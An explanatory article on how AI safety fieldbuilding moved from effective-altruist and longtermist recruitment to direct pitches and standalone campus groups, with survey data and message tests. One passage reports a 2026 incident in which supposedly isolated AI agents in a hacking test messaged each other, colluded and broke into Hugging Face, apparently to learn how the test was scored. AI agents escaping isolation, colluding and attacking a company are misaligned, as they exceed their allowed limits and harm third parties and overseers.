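# Recruiting AI safety researchers without effective altruist or longtermist philosophy

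## How AI safety came to recruit through effective altruism

AI safety is work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI systems. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a language model will deceive the people who train it, and some is policy work, such as drafting rules for the companies that build the largest models. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good through their work, reports in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that only a few dozen people worked on the problem full time in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025. For most of that period, newcomers tended to come through effective altruism, a movement better known at first for its advice on charity. Since about 2022, much of the recruiting has moved to student groups, courses and fellowships that present AI risk as a subject of its own.

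Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, across causes. Its members typically compare charities by, for example, the deaths each prevents per thousand dollars, and give to the better one even if another is closer to home. Many also hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. A longtermist might put preventing an engineered pandemic ahead of treating a disease that kills many people every year, because only the pandemic could end human history. Such a pandemic is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also qualify, even if everyone survived it.

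Fieldbuilding, which some funders call capacity-building, means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on a problem. Examples include a student running a weekly reading group on AI risk and a foundation paying for a summer of supervised research. In AI, the obvious alternative for people with this training is capabilities work, whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. Finding a way to make a model write better code is capabilities work, while finding a way to catch the model hiding a flaw in that code is safety work. The people doing each may have taken the same classes, and either could probably do the other's job.

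### The older route, step by step

Students usually found EA while looking for something else. Aric Floyd, who now hosts videos about AI, searched the web in his late teens for the most effective charities and found GiveWell, an organization that evaluates them. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker in AI governance, found 80,000 Hours through a search about careers before starting university, then read *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill's introduction to EA. Both stories come from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), in which Asya Bergal collected accounts from people whose work she rates highly. Bergal makes fieldbuilding grants at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, until recently called Open Philanthropy.

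EA already asked students to care about a child on another continent as much as a child next door. Longtermists then asked why a child born in 2300 should count for less. If a student accepts that future people count equally, and the future could hold a trillion people, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation. It is hard to find a charity for people now alive that does as much good for the same money. A student can dispute the trillion, or the practice of multiplying huge numbers by tiny probabilities, but one who disputes neither has a reason to put existential risk first.

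That still left the choice of which existential risk to work on. EA groups taught people to compare causes by how large the problem is, how much progress extra effort would bring, and how few people already work on it. AI scored very well on the last criterion when the whole field would have fitted in a lecture room. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, a leading AI safety fellowship, is almost a textbook example of this stage. He co-organized the EA group at the University of Queensland during his physics doctorate, and his interests moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI after he read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Asked to rank his influences, he put the student group first and the book second.

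Few of the stories are that orderly. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had known of these ideas since he was 14 but still expected to go into finance. He credits friends in the Cambridge EA group and a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, who told him he was being too perfectionist about the decision and put him in touch with people doing the work. Brewer came round to AI safety by arguing with friends at Oxford, and guesses that being around them sped this up by about six months. It is therefore unclear how much of this was due to the philosophy and how much to having friends who took the subject seriously. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, found such friends without EA playing any visible part. He joined a reading group that the Harvard AI Safety Team ran, made most of his close friends there, applied to MATS, and stayed on at Redwood afterwards.

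Before about 2022, a student would have struggled to find such company elsewhere on campus. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics wrote off research on AI and existential risk as "very fringe". Another researcher, Naomi Saphra, compared the attitude to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Within EA, the main institutions were taking up the subject. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates Open Philanthropy's adoption of AI safety as a focus area to 2016, and 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since the same year. Ordinary members also shifted, though more slowly. In the *EA Survey 2020*, the average rating of global poverty had fallen steadily since 2015, while the rating of AI risk had risen. This may be because people changed their minds or because different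 people answered the survey.

### What the career surveys found

Open Philanthropy tried twice to measure what had brought people in. The first attempt was an invitation-only survey that ran from September to November 2020. Staff and their advisers picked people they knew and expected to do unusually valuable work, most of them involved or interested in longtermist causes, and 217 answered. Eli Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that, of the credit respondents gave to 34 EA or EA-adjacent influences, 60–70% went to organizations, 20–30% to books and other writing, and 10–20% to groups and discussion platforms. University groups got most of the credit that went to groups, and four of them (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) got 40–55% of it. On a separate question, which let people credit individuals they had dealt with directly, individuals got about 30% of the total, which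 broadly fits the stories of Nanda and Brewer.

Open Philanthropy found that 61% of the people it surveyed had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 68% had studied science, engineering or another technical subject. The funder was in effect surveying people it knew, which may partly explain why four famous universities were so heavily represented.

The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. It covered work on global catastrophic risks in general, so some respondents may not have worked on AI. An open-ended question asked respondents to list the four influences that mattered most to their current path, which could include personal ones such as "my partner". Bergal's team sorted the replies by hand into categories, some of which are listed below.

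| Influence | What it is | Share naming it | Number (of 329) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Student groups, mostly for EA or AI safety | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | 20% | 66 |
| EAG and EAGx | EA conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | Essays and fiction on reasoning and AI risk | 11% | 37 |
| William MacAskill's writing | Books on EA and longtermism | 5% | 17 |
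| Peter Singer's writing | Ethics, especially of giving and of animals | 4% | 14 |
| SERI MATS | Research fellowship, now called MATS | 2% | 6 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | Online course on AI safety | 2% | 5 |

Six in ten respondents named at least one programme or organization that Bergal's team was funding. In the lower rows, MacAskill and Singer, two moral philosophers, drew 31 mentions between them, compared with 11 for the fellowship and the course, which taught AI safety directly. Both programmes were new, though, and had not had time to shape many careers. Yudkowsky's place near the top points to another route into AI safety besides EA, through the rationalist community that grew up around his writing and the web forum LessWrong. Its members shared the worry about AI but had not necessarily come to it through charity.

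Bergal lists several reasons to be cautious about the survey's numbers. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organizations it was assessing, and people answering a funder's survey may have had that funder's grantees in mind. The survey was also partly meant to evaluate the team's own grants. 80,000 Hours, which came second in the table and receives money from the same funder, now cites the survey as evidence that fieldbuilding works. None of this makes the answers false, but it all suggests that they may overstate the influence of the organizations the funder supports.

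The surveys also cannot show which routes work now. Rose thinks most of the influences in the 2020 survey date from 2015 to 2018, and Bergal says the 2023 survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022. The table combines EA groups with AI safety groups, so the 25% figure does not show which kind of group did the recruiting.

A harder limitation is that both surveys asked only people who had already entered the field, which makes it hard to judge EA's effect on recruitment. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 data consist mainly of success stories and contain very little about people who started down the path and left it, or whom the movement put off at the start. A student who left an EA meeting because of its talk about the far future might have made a good safety researcher, but would appear in neither survey. The surveys do show that, among people a major funder already thought valuable,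 EA institutions were among the influences named most often. Bergal's impression is that many more people came through EA than directly through AI safety before 2023, and that encountering AI safety first has since become more common, though she gives no figures for the newer pattern.

### Merge, or grow apart?

By then the field was getting large for a side project of effective altruism. In January 2023, Benjamin Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* raised the 80,000 Hours estimate from 300 full-time workers to 400, and the count for 2025 is well over twice that. Even the later figure is probably low, because it counts staff at known safety organizations and leaves out academics who do similar research under another name. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to public excitement over language models, and doubts that the field would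 have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruiting. That is plausible, but both happened at the same time and nobody has separated their effects.

In June 2023 Claire Zabel (2023), a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, suggested in *EA and Longtermism* that neither effective altruism nor longtermism was a crux for saving the world. Three months later Tom Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, asked whether the EA community should keep growing the AI safety field or whether the two should become distinct. He leaned, with a good deal of uncertainty, towards both growing outwards and away from each other, with AI safety expanding among AI and machine-learning researchers and EA expanding in other causes and as a movement in its own right. His model was EA's existing relationship with global health and animal welfare, fields that it contributes to but that do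 not depend on it.

Michael Plant, a philosopher who replied the next day, compared EA to a university, where people learn what their options are and then go out and pursue the one they choose, without necessarily staying involved. On this view, a recruit who leaves EA for AI safety has used EA as intended, and EA can go on teaching new people. Plant expected AI safety to eventually form its own ecosystem, so that people who cared about it would no longer need to take part in EA.

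The comparison fits global health better than it fitted AI safety in 2023 because, as Plant noted, global health existed before EA and independently of it, whereas AI safety "grew up inside EA". Another commenter gave a rough sense of scale by noting that EA spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, when the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health alone. A graduate who cares about malaria has many places to work. AI safety was only starting to offer that range, although David Manheim pointed out that governments had begun to hire, and guessed that the British government's AI taskforce and related groups had taken on a hundred people.

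Much of the support for separating AI safety from EA came from people worried about the effect on EA. Another reply quoted MacAskill, who feared that AI safety would "end up eating EA" and wanted it to have its own movement. He thought local groups were especially at risk, because an organizer can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. David Nash argued that AI safety was losing out as well. At an EA conference in London, he had met someone who had finished an AI safety fellowship but hadn't realized that the conference covered AI safety. Geoffrey Miller instead wanted more overlap, partly so that people from animal welfare could challenge a field focused almost entirely on humans.

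Manheim also said that, in his experience, many of the "EA" people in AI safety did not accept the movement's distinctive commitments, such as impartiality between causes or moral concern for ever wider circles of beings, and were simply worried about an existential catastrophe they expected soon. If he is right, the EA label was a poor guide to what recruits believed, even while EA institutions were still recruiting them.

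### Where the institutions went

The institutions have since moved somewhat towards Barnes's picture. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA conferences and supports local groups, chose to stay general. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, its new chief executive wrote that "EA is not AI safety; EA is not longtermism", and said the movement's value lies in the question of how best to help others and in the tools for answering it. The strategy has not obviously reduced participation. In *Building sustainable momentum*, the Centre reports that the number of people engaging with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate declines in the two years before.

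By contrast, 80,000 Hours announced in spring 2025, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do. It considered AGI by 2030 plausible and thought there was limited time to influence the outcome before laws and norms became fixed. It would do less to build the EA community and "little to no" research on careers unrelated to AI. Existing material would stay online, and the job board would still list other roles but set a higher bar for them. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 records that it left the charity Effective Ventures and became legally independent on 1 April 2025, and mentions a long period of interim leadership after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Replying to critics, 80,000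 Hours wrote that its purpose was "not to get people into EA" but to help solve the world's most pressing problems.

Funding for AI safety recruitment has separated less from effective altruism. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its largest grantees include the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours as well as MATS, the course provider BlueDot Impact and university groups. A student can now go from a first reading group to a research fellowship without hearing an argument about future generations, though the same funder may have paid for both the group and the fellowship.

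The reasoning behind the new recruiting has also changed less than the pitch. 80,000 Hours says its turn to AI follows from values it already held, including impartiality and sensitivity to how many people a problem affects, and denies that it reflects any change in them. It still thinks those values matter a great deal in certain jobs, such as those with influence over an organization's direction and those where a person could do a lot of harm by accident, "like working at an AI company".

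## The case for AI safety without longtermist premises

A recruiter can argue for AI safety without mentioning future generations. The present-generation case counts only harm to people alive today, and in 2022 several people within EA began urging their colleagues to lead with it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued for this bluntly in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If people lost control of such a system, it could kill the listener and everyone the listener knows. An introduction through longtermism first asks whether descendants in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today, which the listener doesn't need to decide if the danger may be only ten or thirty years away.

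Alexander did not object to longtermism as philosophy, and thought that philosophers who hold it should say so. But he argued that raising it with anyone else starts the wrong argument. A sceptical student ends up debating the moral standing of future people instead of the most important question, which is whether AI is at all likely to kill people soon.

### The argument, premise by premise

Neel Nanda set out a fuller version the same year in a post called *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* ("x-risk" being short for existential risk). It comes down to roughly six premises:

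1. People can build AI systems more capable than any human.
2. There is a fair chance that they will do so within the lifetime of people now alive.
3. Such a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and might kill everyone in the process.
4. Taken together, the chance of this is at least 1%.
5. A 1% chance of everyone dying is bad enough to justify a great deal of work to lower it.
6. People who join the field now can lower it.

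Nanda supports the first premise by pointing to the human brain. Evolution produced general intelligence despite tight limits on energy and on the size of the birth canal, so engineers without those limits may well do better. On timing, he thought existing methods might achieve this, and that if they failed, there would still be time for another approach within his lifetime. The third premise relies on a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. A system that is very capable, makes plans, and understands what power over people would let it do may have reason to seek that power, whatever its final goal. Nanda estimated the risk at 10–20% and offered 1% as a lower bound that a sceptic might accept.

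The fifth premise replaces longtermism. Nanda is sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that a future with more happy people is better for that reason alone, and he gives people alive now more weight than people in the distant future. He also doesn't ask anyone to multiply enormous stakes by tiny probabilities. Engineers already insist that bridges and planes fail far less often than once in a thousand times, for reasons that don't depend on population ethics.

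Nanda conceded that a reasonable person might agree with him about AI and still think climate change, global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem. A commenter also questioned the sixth premise, which he had mostly assumed. An important problem is not worth working on without a decent plan for reducing it, and people in the field disagree about whether much of what is called safety research reduces the risk at all. Longtermists need the sixth premise too, but a much smaller reduction in risk can justify the work if a trillion lives are at stake than if only today's 8 billion count.

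Alexander thought this difference would rarely matter in practice, and had trouble constructing a case where it did. His example was a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and somebody who counts only the living should be indifferent. A longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war, because it would also protect everyone who could be born afterwards. But nobody ever gets to save a billion people for certain, and Alexander admitted that he had included that to make the numbers work. He also calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which good global health charities could save for $30 million. His argument therefore depends heavily on his guess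 that anyone with $30 million to spend on existential risk could probably do much better than one in a million.

### Zabel's reasons for changing the introduction

Claire Zabel was more concerned about the people who weren't joining. She wrote her memo for a July 2022 retreat and published it in June 2023. As a grantmaker, she had seen hints that capable people found EA too utilitarian or too philosophical. They might agree with the ideas but then do something that excited them more. She proposed telling people instead that they and their loved ones might die because a small group was being reckless with technology, and that trying to prevent this is good and noble. This message is close to ordinary morality and resembles the plots of many films.

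Zabel also thought EA was an oddly indirect way to recruit for this work. If her colleagues forgot the movement and then saw the arguments about imminent risk, she doubted they would invent EA and longtermism as the best way to bring in others. She thought they would simply try to convince people that the risks were large and close. The older approach had made more sense when the dangers looked remote, because people probably needed unusual views about the future to work on them. By 2022 AI had visibly improved, and respected institutions had coped badly with a pandemic. Zabel suspected that she and her colleagues overrated the EA route because it had worked on them. She also felt uneasy about introducing people to a broad movement while hoping they would end up in one part of it.

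The strongest objection Zabel could think of to the direct approach was that she knew of relatively few people working full time on existential risk from AI or pandemics who had been drawn in by that argument alone, while a surprisingly large share had come through EA. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because EA groups had spent most of a decade recruiting with EA ideas and hardly anyone had seriously tried the alternative, so there would have been few such recruits even if it worked well. When she published the memo, Zabel added that the objection had seemed truer in 2022 than it did in 2023. She was asking for only a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years, and wanted the EA route kept strong. Some colleagues told her that they particularly wanted people with altruistic, cosmopolitan values around a technology this powerful, which is a reason to keep the EA route even if the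 direct one brings in more people.

### Three motives and what they justify

People may work on AI safety to save themselves, to protect everyone now alive, or for the sake of people not yet born. Recruiting pitches tend to conflate these reasons, though they support very different conclusions.

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a July 2022 post by a 23-year-old man in Britain using the name AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, makes the case from his own risk of death. He combined Cotra's forecast with Carlsmith's estimate of the risk and got a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within 30 years. Actuarial tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from ordinary causes over the same period, so AI accounted for 41% of his 9% total chance of dying young.

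The 41% figure is uncertain. One critic pointed out that if the AI estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 87%. Carlsmith was also estimating the chance that humanity loses control of its future, which some people might survive. But even 3.7% is a lot for a healthy man in his twenties, and a student can understand this kind of comparison without any moral philosophy.

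It is a poor reason to choose a career, however, because one person's work barely changes the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a whole career in AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, and that extinction would come while today's 8 billion people are alive. The worker's own chance of dying then falls by one in 100 million. On the actuarial figures above, a young British man runs about that much risk from ordinary causes every three minutes. The author accepted that selfishness probably could not justify the work, just as it does not justify working on climate change. In a later comment he explained that his reasons were consequentialist (he cared about the total effect on everyone) but that other perspectives motivated him more.

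The same career looks quite different to someone who cares about everyone alive. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk by one in 100 million saves 80 lives in expectation, and cutting it by only one in a billion saves 8. To judge whether that is a lot, a recruit needs to know what else the same effort could achieve. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life at between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for mosquito nets. The table compares two donors with the two safety careers. Only the costs per life saved come from GiveWell, and the other figures are illustrative.

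| Option | Who counts | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Give $2,000 a year for 40 years | People alive now | 15–23 |
| Give $20,000 a year for 40 years | People alive now | 145–229 |
| Career cutting risk by 1 in a billion | People alive now | 8 |
| Career cutting risk by 1 in 100 million | People alive now | 80 |
| Career cutting risk by 1 in a billion | Also 80 billion future people | 88 |
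| Career cutting risk by 1 in 100 million | Also 80 billion future people | 880 |
| Career cutting risk by 1 in a billion | Also a trillion future people | 1,008 |

For someone who would otherwise have an ordinary job and donate $2,000 a year, a safety career that cuts the risk by one in 100 million is justified by its benefit to the present generation alone, since it would save an expected 80 lives and the donations would save 23. If the career cuts the risk by only one in a billion, the donations save more present lives, and the case for the career depends on counting future people. Counting ten times the present population is plenty. A highly paid engineer who would donate $20,000 a year does more good for the living by donating, at either level of risk reduction. At one in a billion, even 80 billion future people are too few to favour the safety job for the engineer, and it takes something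 like the longtermist's trillion.

The bar is higher for whoever pays the salary. Forty years at $150,000 comes to $6 million, which would save between 1,100 and 1,700 lives at GiveWell's prices. A funder who might otherwise buy malaria nets, and who counts only people alive today, needs the career to cut extinction risk by about one in 5 to 7 million. Alexander's guess about the $30 million implies that a $6 million career would do much better than one in 5 million, so on his view the career easily meets this bar. Nobody has measured the effect of a safety career on extinction risk, and reasonable guesses differ by far more than the gap between these options. The value of a career also presumably falls as the field grows, because the thousandth researcher probably adds less than the tenth. However, GiveWell generally expects the cost of saving a life to rise, which would lower the bar.

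In a long reply to Alexander, MacAskill raised another difficulty with counting only people alive today. They also stand to gain enormously if AI goes well, perhaps including cures for whatever would otherwise kill them. Someone who understands how powerful AI could be, but gives no weight to future generations, may decide that a small risk of disaster is worth running to get the benefits sooner. MacAskill thought this view was already common in Silicon Valley. It could be a problem for anyone recruiting people to slow AI down. He also asked what recruits would do if progress stalled and the risk stopped looking imminent. Those who had joined because they cared about the long run would look for the next best way to help it, while those who had joined out of alarm might do anything. He therefore wanted to promote both longtermism and the case based on imminent risk, and see how each caught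 on.

### Catastrophe soon, or harm now

"Near-term risk" can mean a catastrophe expected within years, the sense Alexander and Zabel meant, or harm already occurring, such as a biased program rejecting job applicants. A recruiter can pitch either without mentioning the far future, but the two pitches lead recruits towards different work.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, reject a caricature of the debate over AI's harms in which one camp cares about bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers, and the other cares about extinction. In this caricature, the first camp accuses the second of drawing money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting today, often members of minorities. The second replies that fixing those harms while ignoring uncontrollable AI is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues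 also object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term", because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures of control could do serious damage within a decade.

A pitch about imminent catastrophe leaves out the people being hurt now, and listeners have to take a forecast on trust. Recruiters can talk about existing harms without a forecast, but they then leave out the reason most of them are recruiting, which is the risk that people lose control of AI. A student who joins because chatbots have harmed teenagers may reasonably go on to work on age limits and content filters, which could do a lot of good without affecting that risk. Some technical problems, such as getting a system to do what its designers intended, are relevant to both existing harms and loss of control, so either pitch could lead to the same job.

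Some campaigners worry that talk of extinction crowds out concern about existing harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes said in Nathalie Huber's report for the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. This makes it easier to raise both extinction and existing harms with the same audience, though research money is much harder to divide between the two than public concern.

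### How outsiders respond

People in EA argued about these messages for years with almost no data. Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in the movement, has since run several tests. *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024) reports three of its pilot studies, and longtermism did badly in the two that asked about it. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated various ideas, with some seeing only the name, some only a description, and some both. Longtermism did poorly in all three conditions, and people picked it as their least favourite more often than any other idea.

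In the other, about 1,200 British adults read the name and a description of each idea or cause, then rated it on a seven-point scale. Some of the results were as follows.

| Idea | Average rating out of 7 | Share expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

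Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving and action on climate change. People seem to like AI safety slightly more than effective altruism and a good deal more than longtermism, so a recruiter has more reason to drop longtermism than effective altruism. The result was not obvious in advance, since users of a prediction market had expected effective giving to score higher than AI safety.

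Rethink Priorities warned against reading too much into the pilots. Its description of longtermism mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", while its description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics and nuclear war, and people may prefer concrete things. MacAskill had cited an earlier Rethink Priorities test in which messages about longtermism and existential risk were about equally popular with the educated public. One of the most popular messages in that test was about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children", so perhaps people care about the future when it includes their own descendants. Younger respondents in the pilots also disliked longtermism less than older ones did, which matters if the recruits are mostly students.

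The public has mixed views on warnings of extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, said in a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems matter more.

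People can agree with a statement without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find which had the most potential to mobilize the public. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organizations and wanted to build public demand for regulation, which requires broad support. A fellowship with thirty places can recruit well with a message that fails to move 99% of people. The researchers also note that people already in AI safety are unusual in having been moved to act by warnings of mortal danger. If so, the average response may be a poor guide to how future safety researchers would respond.

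All of these tests used members of the general public and measured liking, agreement or the potential to mobilize people. A better test for recruiters would randomly assign similar students different invitations, then count how many applied and how many were still working on safety a few years later.

### After Hugging Face

Zabel predicted that introducing people to AI risk through EA would look increasingly convoluted and out of touch if transformative AI came to seem close, especially if there were warning shots and more prominent people raising the alarm. Events in 2026 have begun to test this prediction.

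In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been trying to work out how the test was scored. This warning was far less serious than human extinction, but it gives recruiters a real example of the kind of incident they could only ask people to imagine in 2022.

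The opinion-research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages before and after the full story came out. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes its focus groups of American conservatives and liberals, who registered their reactions to a script as they heard it. In late July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of what had happened at Hugging Face, and many people who had taken the catastrophic risks for scaremongering now found them plausible.

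Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that it all sounded like science fiction, and gives no sample size. Still, the comparison fits Nanda's version of the argument quite well. The incident bears directly on whether AI systems will do dangerous things that nobody asked for, which is the question Alexander wanted to argue about. The most effective script also began with current harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children, before moving on to Hugging Face and then to catastrophe. Recruiters may be able to use one kind of near-term pitch to introduce the other instead of choosing between them.

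The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which employees of AI companies signed, is a warning, the other kind of alarm Zabel had in mind. She expected warnings and incidents to push in the same direction, but the focus groups suggest that an incident persuades a wider range of people. Employees might be more credible than their bosses, who have products to sell, though the July groups heard only from the bosses. A letter from people already doing the job may also sway a student choosing a career more than it would the average voter.

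The evidence from 2026 so far supports the part of Zabel's prediction about the direct pitch becoming easier to make. It doesn't show whether the EA introduction now looks convoluted, because the focus groups never heard one. An EA group organizer can tell the Hugging Face story as well as anyone else, and participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes was growing in 2025. The incident removes one old reason for introducing AI risk through EA, since it is harder to call the risk a problem for the distant future when OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company. But most people in the August focus groups hadn't heard of the incident before they heard the script.

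## From effective altruism groups to AI safety groups on campus

A standalone AI safety group is a student or local group devoted to AI safety that is not part of an EA group. Few existed before 2022. In mid-2022, an organizer counted 16 student groups with substantial AI safety activities, most of them EA groups that ran a course on AI alongside their other work. The count reached about 30 by November 2022 and about 70 in 2024.

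The early courses showed why organizers might want a separate name. A computer science student who sees a poster for effective altruism has no particular reason to think it involves computers. In spring 2022, Georgia Tech's EA group ran an AI safety course for 33 people, about 30 of whom had never been involved with the group. About 15 of the participants left the course planning to work in AI safety.

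### What a group does with a new student

The Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment were among the first standalone groups. In autumn 2022 they grew from about 15 students reading papers together once a week into two large organizations. They advertised on the mailing lists and course pages of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and got well-connected students to message their friends. They pitched alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intended, mainly as technically fascinating and secondarily as important.

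*University groups as impact-driven truth-seeking teams* describes the advice that organizers of EA groups usually hear: find altruistic people, share EA ideas with them, and give them somewhere to build skills. AI safety groups recruit mathematicians first and have to hope they will come to care about the risk, while EA groups have to hope that the altruistic people they recruit will develop the skills.

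In 2024, organizers from 13 AI safety groups pooled their experience in a guide for others. Around 15 of them also met at a workshop and voted on claims about how to run a group. Some of the results follow (the half votes presumably came from people who half agreed).

| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if it sounds gloomy | 3.5 | 8 |
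| Introductory courses should accept fewer than half of applicants | 9 | 2 |
| Selection should put talent ahead of motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Participants should do the reading during the session | 9 | 2 |
| Research projects are generally a good next step after the course | 7 | 5 |
| Groups should try to work with a campus AI ethics club | 8 | 0.5 |
| It is fine to hold socials jointly with the campus EA group | 3.5 | 9 |

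Organizers seem to have wanted to talk openly about catastrophe without dwelling on how likely they thought it was. This was a change from 2022, when advice to new groups included leaving "existential risk" out of publicity to look more mainstream. Some groups still lead up to the subject slowly. The founders of one at the University of Buenos Aires advertised a course on AI's effects on society and used the readings to introduce the heavier topics. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular.

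The groups' main activity is an unpaid reading course, which they call a fellowship. The Harvard and MIT groups received more than 230 applications for theirs in autumn 2022 and enrolled about 130 people in 13 weekly sections. All but one of the facilitators had done research on the topic they were teaching. The organizers spread a standard seven-week syllabus over ten longer meetings so that people could do the reading and eat during the sessions. About 60 participants were still attending towards the end of term. Many of them most liked the material on interpretability, which is research into what goes on inside a model, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many of their classmates had left. In March 2023, the Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard group had 35 members.

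An EA group's introductory course has the same format but teaches people to compare causes, and AI is only one of the causes they might choose. In practice, their choices may not vary much. A former group president wrote in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that "every highly engaged EA I know has converged on AI safety", though this describes one person's acquaintances.

AI safety groups select more openly for technical preparation than EA groups do. AISST expects participants in its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, the current version of the Harvard course, to know the basics of neural networks and reinforcement learning. MIT AI Alignment's membership application takes about an hour and has a technical portion. The Centre for Effective Altruism tells EA organizers to recruit broadly at the start of the semester and then concentrate on highly engaged members, so EA groups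 select for interest in EA ideas. The vote on talent suggests that the two kinds of group are more alike than their entry requirements imply, since most AI safety organizers would not choose an able student over a keen one.

After the course, an AI safety group can offer research, which has no obvious equivalent in an EA group. The Harvard and MIT groups paired 20 students with mentors in 2022. One organizer saw the projects mostly as a way to learn research skills, and had told students that some projects would probably not be useful for alignment. The 2024 guide reports mixed success at best for research inside groups, largely because few campuses have enough people to supervise it. Its contributors preferred to send members to outside programmes such as MATS or SPAR, which matches beginners with researchers for part-time remote projects.

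Both kinds of group hold retreats. AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT held two in autumn 2022 for 85 people, with guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Several participants at each said they had become much more likely to pursue a career in the field. Statements made at the end of a good weekend are poor evidence of what careers people will choose, but students benefit from spending time with possible employers whatever they decide. The former EA president also ran a retreat, for newcomers from four universities, and felt like a failure for not having convinced any of them to take EA seriously, even though that wasn't officially the goal. An AI safety retreat can succeed by teaching people something or introducing them to someone, even if nobody changes their mind about ethics.

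The last step is referral, in which an AI safety group tells members about openings at research fellowships and safety organizations and introduces its strongest members to people who work there. An EA group can refer students to more places, including 80,000 Hours for careers advice and conferences that cover several causes, but a student who already wants to work on AI may not need so many options.

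### Five times as many applications

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of group comes from Kuhan Jeyapragasan (kuhanj on the EA Forum), who had run Stanford's EA group before helping to run MIT's AI safety group. In June 2023 he argued that extra effort should go to AI safety groups. MIT's AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as its EA programmes that year, with similar amounts of outreach, and the gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students with top results in international competitions or significant research experience had taken part in the AI safety programmes, while very few such students had taken part in the EA ones.

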